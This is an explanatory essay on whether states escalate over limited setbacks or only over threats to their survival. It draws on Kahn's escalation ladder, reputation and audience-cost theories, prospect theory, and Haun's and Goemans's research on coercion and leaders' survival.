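# Do States Escalate over Limited Setbacks or Only over Threats to Their Survival? Thresholds and Tripwires in Interstate Crises

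## Setbacks, core interests and escalation thresholds

States in a crisis sometimes absorb a loss and sometimes answer it with force. A government may only protest if it loses an aircraft to a rival, but it will almost certainly go to war if a hostile army nears its capital. Scholars of international security have argued since the Cold War about where the threshold for using force lies between these extremes and what determines it, because a state that misjudges a rival's threshold can cause a war that neither wanted.

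The size of a loss cannot by itself explain how strongly a state responds, as two cases involving China show. In April 2001 a US Navy reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. China lost the fighter and its pilot but did not use force. It sent the American crew home after 11 days and released the aircraft about three months later. Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, attributes this outcome to cool-headed leaders on both sides. In late 1950, however, China sent an army into Korea to fight the American-led United Nations forces driving towards its border, although those forces had taken nothing from China.

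### What a state can lose

A limited setback is a loss of territory, forces, influence or technology that leaves the state and its rulers in place. It can still be severe, such as the loss of a province or an army.

A core interest is something a state treats as necessary to its existence, independence or home territory. Each government decides for itself what qualifies, and outsiders can find it hard to tell what it has decided. CNA's *US NATO Russian Strategic Stability in Ukraine* (2023), a study from an American defence research organisation, identifies two large ambiguities in the war in Ukraine: what Russia counts as Russian territory, and when Western support becomes direct involvement. The first matters here because a Ukrainian advance into annexed land threatens a core interest if Moscow regards the land as part of its homeland, but is a limited setback if Moscow regards it as a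 gain it could give up.

Regime survival is the continued rule of the present leaders or system, and it can be at risk when the state itself is not. The American invasion of 2003 ended Saddam Hussein's rule, but Iraq survived as a state. Argentina's defeat in the Falkland Islands in 1982 did not endanger the country's existence, but it was more than a limited loss for the military junta that had ordered the invasion. The junta's head, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days.

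Anyone predicting a response therefore has to ask whose survival is in question, because leaders who expect to lose power or their lives if defeated may fight on over something the country could do without. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Army, separately lists national survival, the security of the leadership or regime, and the survival of a state's nuclear deterrent among the critical interests most likely to bring escalation if threatened. Morgan uses the same distinction between state and leadership to argue that NATO could seek victory in a war with Russia only if it defined victory in a way that threatened neither the Russian state nor its leaders.

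### Escalation, deterrence and compellence

The standard definition of escalation comes from RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and three colleagues wrote for the US Air Force. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Under this definition, more violence of a kind that both sides already expect is not escalation. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima was escalation because American and Japanese leaders both saw it as the start of a new phase of the war. The US submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had wrecked the Japanese economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the conflict.

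A state can also recognise an escalation and choose not to respond. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel, hoping to draw it into the fighting and split the coalition against Iraq, but Israel stayed out. The disagreement over setbacks is mostly about whether states respond to an escalation they have recognised.

Strategists sort escalation by direction. Vertical escalation means using more force, through new weapons, new kinds of target or heavier attacks. Horizontal escalation means extending a conflict to more places or parties, as when the United States carried the Vietnam War into Cambodia. The categories overlap, and the 2008 RAND study adds a third, political escalation, in which a state widens its aims or drops its restraints. Direction can considerably affect how a rival responds. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered answering a Soviet attack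 on Western Europe by striking the Soviets or their allies somewhere weaker, such as Cuba or the Far East. The idea failed when critics pointed out that Moscow might care little about losses at the edges if it was winning in Europe. CNA judges that both sides in Ukraine may find horizontal escalation easier to deter, since each understands the danger of two nuclear powers fighting directly. Vertical escalation is harder to judge there because the effects of Western help may build up slowly.

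States threaten escalation to deter or compel their rivals. Deterrence aims to stop a rival from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence, a word coined by the economist Thomas Schelling, aims to make a rival stop, act or give something back. The United States tried both on Iraq in 1990 and 1991. It warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons, and he did not. Morgan presumes this was because the US defence secretary had hinted at a nuclear reply. The United States also demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, but Iraqi forces stayed until an army drove them out. Compellence is usually harder, partly because a government that gives in accepts a setback in public, while one that heeds a deterrent threat keeps what it has and can say that it never planned to act.

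Deterrence can work by punishment, which threatens to harm a rival if it acts, or by denial, which persuades the rival that the act would fail. The RAND team considers punishment the weaker of the two when the sides have unequal stakes. A state that believes it has a great deal at stake will endure more harm, and it will also doubt the threat if it thinks the other side cares less. Reassurance also matters, because a state has little reason to hold back if it expects to be punished anyway.

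### Kahn's ladder

The best-known picture of escalation is the 44-rung ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, drew in *On Escalation* (1965). Five years earlier, Kahn had written as if escalation would probably run out of control. According to an article in the British magazine Prospect, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. A 1965 review in The Harvard Crimson describes the bottom of the ladder as an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top as a "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has.

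Kahn arranged the rungs in seven groups. The first covers manoeuvring short of a crisis, and the next three cover crises that he called traditional, intense and bizarre. The last three involve attacks on the superpowers' homelands, beginning with strikes meant as an example, then war against military targets, and finally war against civilians. Six thresholds, which he also called firebreaks, separate the groups, and the character of the conflict changes sharply at each one. The lowest, "don't rock the boat", separates diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations from a real crisis. At the second, people stop regarding nuclear war as unthinkable. The third is the first use of a nuclear weapon.

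Kahn thought this third firebreak clearer than any other line available once a war has begun. In passages from the book collected by the Hudson Institute, he argues that convention and emotion both uphold it, and that it is unusually easy to define. But he also thought that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken it, and that states can seldom restore a custom once they have broken it.

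He presented the ladder as a metaphor and called it "a methodological device" for setting out a strategist's options and studying how crises grow and subside. Many paths led from a minor crisis to all-out war, but he insisted that states need not follow any of them to the end. He devoted a chapter to the ladder's defects. The rungs are unevenly spaced and differ in importance, Soviet leaders would probably not picture the same ladder as American ones, and the metaphor works only if governments under extreme stress remain rational and able to communicate.

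Later writers have been more critical of Kahn's ladder. The RAND team object that "you cannot fall up a ladder", because climbing takes deliberate effort, while states often escalate without meaning to and find it much harder to come back down. They prefer the image of a party crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. More than half of Kahn's rungs also involve nuclear weapons, and Mazarr and colleagues count only a handful that feature conventional fighting. The ladder therefore gives the least detail on crises in which a state has lost an aircraft, an island or an ally and must decide how to respond.

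Researchers have tried to rebuild the escalation ladder from evidence. *Evaluating Escalation*, a study based on a survey of foreign policy experts in several countries, ranks actions by the means a state uses, with more physically present and more visible actions on the higher rungs. The experts' rankings are some guide to how governments perceive an act, but they cannot show how governments would respond.

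### Thresholds, red lines and tripwires

A threshold is the point at which a state's response changes in kind, whether or not the state has announced it. China had a threshold in Korea in 1950 that Washington failed to see. A red line is a threshold that a state announces, with a threat attached to crossing it. Taiwanese independence is a red line for Beijing, which passed a law in 2005 providing for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes. A tripwire is an arrangement meant to trigger a response when a specified event occurs. During the Cold War, the United States, Britain and France kept garrisons in West Berlin that were far too small to hold the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed their soldiers and made it very hard for the three governments to stand aside. The response to a tripwire need not be force. States might agree, for example, only that whoever detects an accident with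 an advanced AI system will warn the others.

All three depend on what people believe. Morgan writes that thresholds exist "purely in the minds of the parties involved", so one side may cross a line it did not know was there. This is usually called inadvertent escalation. The act is deliberate, but the party that takes it does not realise how the other side will see it. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on air defences because the missiles suited the job. Tomahawks had not been used in the conflict before, and Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

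The mistake in Korea had worse consequences. American officials considered whether China might intervene, but dismissed the possibility. Beijing tried to signal that it intended to fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Historians long assumed that the advance towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked the intervention. The RAND team cite later work by the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who used Chinese records to argue that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, far to the south. If Christensen is right, the American-led forces had crossed that threshold weeks before they came near the river. Mazarr and colleagues treat the same advance as a case of cumulative escalation, in which no single step need look decisive. The two readings are hard to reconcile in detail,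 which shows that a threshold can remain uncertain even after the archives open.

Clearer announcements would prevent some of these errors, but states have reasons to stay quiet. Revealing a threshold often reveals a weakness. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen warned that conventional NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines might lead Moscow to fear a disarming nuclear strike and consider using its own nuclear weapons first. The Soviet government could hardly have made that argument without admitting how exposed its forces were. France goes further and makes vagueness a policy. It threatens nuclear retaliation against any state that endangers its vital interests, but declines to say what those interests are.

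Sometimes a government cannot reveal its threshold because it does not decide how to respond until the event happens. The RAND team doubted that American analysts could predict their own government's reaction to the destruction of US satellites. A public commitment does not remove the uncertainty, because rivals may not believe it. Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality by treaty, and Germany knew of the guarantee when it invaded in 1914, but German leaders did not believe that Britain would fight over "a scrap of paper". A state may have to find a rival's thresholds by approaching them carefully. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes American policy in the first phase of that war as "learning by doing".

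### Three views of what makes the difference

According to a Georgetown Security Studies Review account of Kahn's work (2022), further escalation is especially likely when a state faces a threat to its existence and when it is at a disadvantage at the current level of fighting. A state can easily be at a disadvantage without its existence being threatened, and much of the disagreement is about what it will do then.

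One view is that limited setbacks provoke escalation because leaders feel losses more keenly than gains and may lose political support at home if they back down. Another is that states tolerate limited setbacks, even severe ones, and escalate only when a rival threatens a core interest or the regime's survival. A third is that a state will accept a small loss if it expects no further losses, but will fight over the same loss if it expects worse to follow.

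## The view that limited setbacks provoke escalation

On this view, a government may fight over an island or an outpost that it could safely give up. Its leaders dislike losses and fear for their support at home, and they may also worry that rivals will expect them to yield again.

### Reputation

Schelling made the classic argument from reputation in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wrote that nobody doubted the United States would fight for California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt it would fight for France. The United States had to work to make its promises to distant places believable, he argued, and this made those promises depend on one another. It was in effect telling Moscow that it had to react in one place because otherwise Moscow would not believe it would react in another.

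Schelling argued that if the United States let the Soviets have California, it could not persuade them that it would fight for Oregon or Florida, and they could regard an attack over Texas as a breach of promise. He explained the American commitment to Berlin in the same way. In his view, American help for India against China in 1962 was meant to restrain China and reassure other governments, and was "not a debt owed to the Indians". But he also wrote that many territories were not worth a war, and that no number of treaties would identify the United States with Pakistan as closely as with Britain.

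The argument depends on rivals not knowing how much a defender would lose by fighting. Suppose the loss is somewhere between 0 and 10, and only the defender knows the figure. The defender resists a demand if it would lose more by yielding than by fighting. If a challenger demands something worth 4 and gets it, the challenger learns that the defender's loss from fighting would be above 4. Its best guess of that loss rises from 5 to 7, so it can demand more next time, and so can any other state that was watching. A defender that foresees this may fight over something worth 4 even if it would lose 5 or 6 by fighting.

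Several scholars have found little evidence of such reasoning in the historical record. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict what Washington would do in Europe or East Asia. Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances, so a reputation for weakness does not form. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied how Nazi leaders judged Britain and France in the 1930s and how Western officials judged Soviet threats during the Cold War. He found that they considered the rival's current power and its interest in the dispute rather than whether it had backed down before. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his own deadlines over West Berlin pass, but Western officials did not take his threats less seriously. If Press is right, a state gains nothing by fighting over a minor issue to protect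 its reputation.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that this research looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. A country's record shapes what others believe about its interests, so an official who says that a rival does not care about some territory may be relying on the record without mentioning it. The record also matters most before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start one. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than fight. A historian who read only the papers from the crisis would find no direct evidence of that reasoning.

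They tested the argument on a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001. They scored a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and gradually reduced the score to zero over ten years. A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. When they allowed for some countries being involved in more disputes than others, the ratio fell but stayed above two. States that had played no part in the original dispute were also more likely to challenge a country that had yielded, but only by about 60 per cent. A change of leader did not erase a country's reputation.

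The effect depended heavily on what the dispute was about. A country that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect was not quite statistically significant. This supports a weaker claim than Schelling's. Giving up land gives a state strong reason to expect more demands for land, but yielding over something else gives it much less reason to fear for its borders. The statistics are compatible with the position of a critic of the reputation argument who, writing in the online magazine War on the Rocks, accepts that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries but denies that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

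The study is good evidence that yielding makes later challenges more likely. But disputes between any given pair of states are rare, so even a doubled risk may be small. The study also measures what challengers do after a state yields, not whether states resist or retaliate to avoid those challenges. There is some evidence that they do. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research by Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic, who found that among long-standing rivals, a country that had backed down in one crisis was more likely to start a later dispute. In 1975 the Ford administration responded aggressively when Cambodia seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, partly to show resolve after the defeat in Vietnam.

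### Audience costs

A leader's own public may also make it hard to accept a loss. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and not carrying it out. In the model, two states dispute a prize, and at each moment either can escalate, back down or attack. A state that backs down at the start loses only the prize, but the political damage to its leader from backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

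Suppose that the prize is worth 10 and that each side would lose 12 by going to war. For each day the crisis lasts, the leader of state A would lose 2 more by backing down, and the leader of state B would lose 1 more. On the first day, both would rather give up the prize than fight. After six days, A's leader would lose as much by retreating as by going to war, and from then on A will fight before it yields. B reaches the same point after twelve days. If each side knew everything about the other, B would concede immediately, because it could see that A would outlast it. In Fearon's model, however, neither side knows how much the other expects to lose in a war. Both may hold on too long in the hope that the other will give way, and they can end up at war over a prize that neither would have fought for at the outset.

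Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down. He also found that publicly known differences in military strength and in the stakes do not directly affect who yields once a crisis has begun, because both governments took them into account before entering it.

The advantage is least secure when the prize is small. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, kept Fearon's game but added leaders who never back down and whom other leaders can imitate. In the example above, A would expect B to retreat early at a rate of about 20 per cent a day, while B would expect A to do so at about 10 per cent. Each day that B holds out is therefore stronger evidence of stubbornness than each day that A does. Özyurt proves that greater exposure to audience costs can leave a leader worse off if the prize is worth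 little compared with the cost of attacking, or if each side already thinks the other quite likely to be stubborn.

Michael Tomz used a survey experiment, published in 2007, to test whether audience costs exist. He told American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Disapproval of the US president was 16 percentage points higher among those who read that the president had threatened to use force and then done nothing (49 per cent) than among those who read that the president had stayed out (33 per cent). Researchers who repeated this kind of experiment in seven democracies in early 2023 found the effect in every country, although on average it was about half the size of the original American estimate.

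Tomz's results fit only part of Fearon's model. Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found no sign that a president faced a larger penalty for backing down after a show of force than after a verbal threat alone. The penalty grew only if the president backed down after fighting had begun. If so, leaders cannot gradually increase the penalty for retreat as a crisis continues, contrary to Fearon's model.

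Evidence from real crises is harder to obtain. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, describe the conventional view that nobody can measure audience costs, because a leader who expected a heavy penalty would never back down and so would never incur it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, think the theory can still be tested, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats and historians can see what happens to them. They reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much.

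One reason is that leaders avoid committing themselves. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the leader did not already have. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences", which let them say later that the rival's action was not the kind they had meant, or that some smaller measure had fulfilled the threat. Leaders who did issue a clear ultimatum almost always did so because their government had already decided to fight.

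Snyder and Borghard's other main finding is that publics care more about policy than about whether a leader has been consistent. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In 1898 British and French expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda on the Upper Nile. The British public was already furious about the French advance when the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his hard-line diplomatic correspondence, which seemed to limit his room to compromise. Members of his cabinet were also pressing him to stand firm, though he was inclined to be more flexible.

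This is a serious objection to Fearon's mechanism but a weaker one to the view that setbacks provoke escalation. Snyder and Borghard found plenty of evidence that publics care about national honour, whether or not the leader has made a threat. The public may therefore also punish a leader who accepts an insult in silence. In that case it is reacting to the loss rather than to a broken threat, so vague language will not protect the leader. Snyder and Borghard rightly treat this as a different theory from Fearon's, because it predicts pressure to escalate even when a government has announced no red line.

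Snyder and Borghard also argued that foreign leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not understand a democratic leader's domestic position. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans a related question. In their scenario, a foreign leader threatened to remove a US base from a neighbouring country by force and then backed down. The share of respondents who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader had made no threat. The drop was about the same for a dictator as for an elected leader. For both kinds of leader, the share who expected an attack was also more than 20 points higher when there was a threat. Ordinary Americans can therefore follow the logic of audience costs when a survey sets it out for them. The survey does not show whether a leader like Khrushchev followed it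 in 1962, and Snyder and Borghard think he did not.

Audience costs can also restrain a leader. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, argue that if the public dislikes inconsistency, it should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. A government that has publicly ruled out force over some territory would find it easier to accept losing it.

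### Loss aversion

The arguments from reputation and audience costs both assume that leaders calculate well. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually choose between risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or think they ought to have. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Each further gain or loss also affects them less, so a second loss of 10 hurts less than the first.

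In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on this. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. They estimated the figures from the choices of 25 graduate students. Suppose that a rival has taken something worth 10. The government can accept the loss, or it can fight with an even chance of recovering everything or of losing 20 in all. On average the two options cost the same. The sure loss of 10, however, has a value of about −17.1, while the gamble has a value of half of −31.4, or about −15.7, so the government fights. (This leaves out a further part of the theory, the weighting of probabilities, which would make the gamble slightly more attractive here.)

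The government makes the opposite choice if it has already come to terms with its loss. Its reference point is then its reduced position, so accepting the loss has a value of zero and fighting offers an even chance of gaining or losing 10.

| Reference point | Accept | Fight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before the loss | −17.1 | −15.7 | Fight |
| Position after the loss | 0 | −4.7 | Accept |

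The effect in this example is also modest. The factor of 2.25 applies equally to both options in the first row, so it does not affect the choice between them. The preference for fighting comes from the exponent of 0.88, and the government would lose that preference once the chance of the worse outcome rose above about 54 per cent. Loss aversion of this size could push a government into a war that was nearly an even bet, but it could not explain a war against hopeless odds unless the leaders had also misjudged the odds.

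Jeffrey Taliaferro applied the theory to great powers in *Balancing Risks* (2004). He argued that they run large risks in regions that matter little to their security because senior officials refuse to accept losses of power, status or prestige. His cases include Germany's part in the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, the American war in Korea, and Japan's decisions to keep fighting in China and then to attack the United States. Morocco fits the view best, because Germany had limited interests there but its leaders risked war with France over French expansion, which they saw as a blow to Germany's standing. Japan's attack on the United States fits less well, because the American oil embargo of 1941 was more than a limited setback and threatened Japan's ability to fight at all.

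The standard objection is that scholars usually choose the reference point after they know what happened. They conclude that a state that fought was comparing its position with a better one in the past, and that a state that gave way had adjusted to its new position. As the table shows, the theory can therefore be used to explain either outcome from the same facts. Taliaferro tried to avoid this by using official records to establish what leaders expected their country's position to be. But leaders often disagree among themselves, and they may describe a situation as a loss to win support for a policy they already favour. Researchers can use the theory to predict a state's decision only if they can fix the reference point from evidence that predates it.

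The political scientist Jack Levy pointed out that people adjust to gains faster than to losses. After a *fait accompli*, in which one state takes something and leaves its rival to accept the loss or escalate, the taker may soon regard what it took as its own, while the loser still regards it as stolen. Both then see themselves as facing a loss, and both are willing to gamble. This version of the argument predicts that a quick seizure of territory will be more dangerous than the territory's value suggests, especially in the first weeks.

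### Status and humiliation

Some losses matter because others see them. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), Jonathan Renshon defined status as a state's standing in a hierarchy, as others judge it, and argued that states compare themselves with a small group of peers rather than the whole world. He estimated each state's standing from records of which countries sent diplomats to which. States with less standing than their military and economic strength would lead them to expect were more likely to start conflicts. He also examined governments that took greater risks to rescue their standing, including Russia in 1914 and Britain at Suez in 1956.

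In *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020), Joslyn Barnhart argues that states often try to restore their image through force after a defeat they think they should not have suffered, but not always against the country that humiliated them. France lost Alsace and Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and was too weak to take them back. Ten years later it seized Tunisia, which had done it no comparable harm. Researchers who looked only at France's next crisis with Germany would miss this response.

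The delay also makes the argument harder to test, because a great power uses force somewhere in most decades and a historian can nearly always find an earlier humiliation to explain it. Statistical comparisons help, and Barnhart found in hers that great powers that had lost territory against their will were more likely than others to attempt territorial gains later. But countries that lose territory may also have more ambitious governments or worse neighbours, and those causes are hard to separate from humiliation.

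The view implies several predictions that competing views do not. A state should sometimes fight over a loss that threatens neither the country nor its rulers, even when it has good reason to believe the rival will take nothing more. The same loss should be more dangerous in public than in secret, since a hidden loss cannot damage a reputation or anger voters. A state may also retaliate against a third country that had nothing to do with the original loss. The 2001 collision over the South China Sea is some evidence against the view, because China publicly lost a pilot and did not use force. However, the United States sent Beijing a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the death, and those who explain escalation by status and honour would expect such a gesture to make restraint easier.

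## The view that only threats to core interests or regime survival do

On this view, governments risk war only when a rival endangers their country's independence, its home territory or their own rule. They protest over lesser losses and may retaliate in small ways. This makes China's restraint after the 2001 collision easier to explain, because losing a fighter and its pilot did not make China less secure or bring its leaders closer to losing power.

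### The balance of interests

The argument starts from the idea that the side with more at stake in a dispute will accept more risk. Suppose that two states would each lose 100 in a war, and that the first would lose 20 by giving way while the second would lose 80. The first does better to yield once it thinks the chance that holding out will lead to war is above 20 per cent, and the second only once it thinks that chance is above 80 per cent. If each government knows roughly how much the other cares, the one with less at stake will give way early. Scholars call this difference in stakes the balance of interests.

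Soviet conduct in the Cold War often fits this view. In 1956 the Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary, on its own border, when Hungary's new government tried to leave the Soviet alliance. When Egypt expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972, the Soviet Union lost much of its position in the Middle East but brought the advisers home.

Alexander George and Richard Smoke made the historical case in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), a study of crises in the early Cold War. They thought American strategists had worked too hard at making commitments look firm and paid too little attention to the interests behind them. In their view, a rival judges a commitment largely by how much the defender values what it has promised to protect, and signalling cannot make up for a weak interest. George later applied the same reasoning to coercion. He argued that President Kennedy improved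 his chances in the Cuban missile crisis by demanding only that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. Moscow would have had more reason to resist if Kennedy had also demanded the end of Fidel Castro's government.

George and Smoke's position implies that a state can do much less than Schelling thought to make its distant promises believable by tying them together. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours fewer commitments abroad, concludes that a promise to defend a third country is less credible when that country's fate is not vital to the defender.

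Nuclear threats are a difficult test for the argument. Betts (1987), in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance*, used declassified documents to study crises over Berlin, Korea, the Taiwan Strait and the Middle East, in which the United States, and occasionally the Soviet Union, made vague nuclear threats. These crises do not cleanly separate the balance of interests from the main alternative explanation, the balance of power, in which the side with the stronger forces prevails whatever the stakes. The United States had far more nuclear weapons for most of the period, and each side could usually claim to be defending something it already had.

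The balance of interests only partly explains the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. The Eisenhower administration accepted the Chinese Nationalists' loss of the Dachen Islands, and the US Navy helped evacuate them. The administration then hinted that it might use nuclear weapons over Quemoy and Matsu, two other Nationalist island groups just off the Chinese coast. None of these islands was essential to the United States, and Quemoy and Matsu very probably mattered more to Beijing than to Washington, yet Beijing offered talks. The balance of interests can explain why Washington gave up the Dachens, but it does much less to explain why Washington made nuclear threats over Quemoy and Matsu.

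### Weak states and great powers

Haun (2010), in *On Death Ground*, asks why great powers' threats against weak states often fail, even though a great power can usually invade a weak state. He argues that military superiority tempts great powers to demand too much. If a weak state would lose its independence or homeland by giving in, no threat can make giving in the better choice, and the state will resist if it has the means. The great power usually has less at stake, since by definition the weak state cannot threaten its survival. Haun points out that even a terrorist nuclear explosion in Washington would not end the United States. He notes exceptions to this imbalance, particularly when the demand does not endanger the weak state's survival either.

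Haun collected 116 crises between great powers and weaker states from 1918 to 2003. He focused on 77 in which the great power used threats or limited force to make its target do something that outsiders could observe, such as withdrawing troops. For each, he judged whether a concession would threaten the target's control of its people, home territory or government, or the viability of its economy. This definition of survival is broad, and closer to core interests than to the literal death of a state. For example, he counted the Soviet Union's 1939 demand for some islands and a border change from Finland as a threat to survival because it involved Finnish home territory.

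His hypothesis correctly predicted 51 of the 77 outcomes, or 66 per cent, but always predicting success would have been right 56 per cent of the time, because coercion succeeded in 43 of the cases. Nine of the hypothesis's correct predictions also depend on an exception it makes for weak states that have no means to resist. Without those nine, its accuracy falls to 55 per cent.

On Haun's list, coercion failed in about 14 of the 20 cases where a demand threatened a state's survival and the state could resist, and in about 20 of the other 57. Weak states therefore resisted at a much higher rate when their survival was threatened, but more of the cases of resistance were over lesser demands. Libya, for example, repeatedly defied France and the United States in the 1980s over demands that Haun did not regard as threats to its survival. Conversely, Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938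 and Serbia gave up Kosovo in 1999, though Haun counts both demands as threats to survival.

Haun then controlled for other influences, including military power, shared borders and sanctions. Great powers were still less likely to achieve their aims when they threatened the target's survival. This result was statistically significant in four of his five models, though in some only at the lenient 10 per cent level. It is also fragile, since Haun reports that it would no longer be significant if slightly more than 5 per cent of the successes were changed to partial successes.

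Great powers got their way in nine of the ten cases in which they demanded a change of regime, even though such demands should meet the fiercest resistance. Haun explains this by the way great powers choose their targets. Six of the ten weak states had no means to resist, and great powers that expected real resistance tended to invade without trying coercion first. Regime change was the aim in a third of the crises in which a great power used brute force, but in only 13 per cent of those in which it tried to compel the target.

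Haun also tested the idea that weak states resist because they expect further demands. It correctly predicted only 43 per cent of the outcomes to which it applied. This is weak evidence against the idea, because Haun judged whether a state would expect further demands by whether the great power had deployed enough force to back them up, and a large force nearby also makes it more dangerous to refuse the current demand.

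All these figures concern resistance, not escalation. When a weak state refuses a demand, the great power usually decides whether to attack. Haun's evidence shows fairly well what weak states will refuse to give up, but only indirectly when a state will itself raise the level of force.

### When the ruler's survival is at stake

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled the leader as the public's agent, who knows more than the public about a foreign conflict. Voters who cannot tell whether a war was a good idea may judge it by the result and remove any leader who loses. That discourages leaders from starting foolish wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on. Economists call the same behaviour "gambling for resurrection" in managers of failing banks, who make risky loans because only a large gain can save them.

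Suppose a country is losing a war. It can settle on terms worth 60 to it, on a scale from 0 to 100. If it fights on, it has a 20 per cent chance of a victory worth 100 and an 80 per cent chance of a heavy defeat worth 20. Fighting on is worth 36 on average (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20), so the country would do better to settle. But its leader expects to lose office after any defeat, including a settlement on these terms. A leader who cares only about staying in office will therefore fight on for the 20 per cent chance of victory.

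A leader who also cares about the country might not fight on, because doing so leaves the country 24 worse off on average. A leader who counted that loss in full would gamble only if office were worth more than 120, which is more than the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the country. The gamble also loses its appeal if the leader has a better than 20 per cent chance of surviving a settlement. The theory therefore applies best to leaders who put themselves well ahead of their countries and do not expect to survive a settlement.

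In *Fighting for Survival*, Hein Goemans (2000) compared what happened to leaders after wars to find out which of them are in that position. He distinguished three outcomes: staying in power, losing power, and losing power with exile, prison or death as well. He sorted their governments into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. A mixed regime represses its opponents and shuts some groups out of power, but not thoroughly enough to keep its leaders safe from them. Goemans found that only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and be punished further after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one.

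For example, suppose a leader values staying in office at 10, losing it safely at 0, and exile, prison or death at −20. Assume also that a disastrous defeat brings the worst fate to any leader, that a dictator can survive a moderate defeat, and that a democratic leader who loses moderately retires safely. The chance of victory is again 20 per cent, so fighting on is worth −14 to each leader (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20).

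| Leader | Settle for a moderate loss | Fight on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 10 | −14 | Settle |
| Democratic leader | 0 | −14 | Settle |
| Leader of a mixed regime | −20 | −14 | Fight on |

The democratic leader settles here, unlike the leader in the earlier example, because a disastrous loss would bring something worse than losing office. The leader of the mixed regime gambles because a moderate loss would be as bad for that leader as a disastrous one. Goemans found that wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

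Goemans's *War and Punishment*, also published in 2000, applied the argument to the First World War. He classed imperial Germany as a mixed regime and argued that its leaders raised their war aims as their prospects worsened because they feared that a peace without gains would bring revolution. Defeat and revolution both came in November 1918, and the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands.

Goemans's evidence mostly concerns how leaders end wars, while the dispute over setbacks is more about how they enter or widen them. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans 2010) extended the argument to the decision to fight. In its model, leaders concede more to keep the peace when the outcome has less effect on whether they stay in office and when losing office is less dangerous. The model correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic government were more often involved in wars.

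Saddam Hussein's choices in February 1991 show how the manner of a loss can matter more than its size. According to Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015), on the eve of the American-led ground offensive Saddam accepted a Soviet plan that would have given the Iraqi army 21 days to leave Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush insisted on 48 hours. Iraq would have lost Kuwait under either timetable, but to leave in two days its army would have had to abandon its heavy weapons. That would have exposed Iraq's southern border and humiliated Saddam in front of his enemies at home. He refused and faced a ground war that he had little chance of winning. Shia and Kurdish revolts broke out soon after the defeat, so he had reason to fear his enemies at home.

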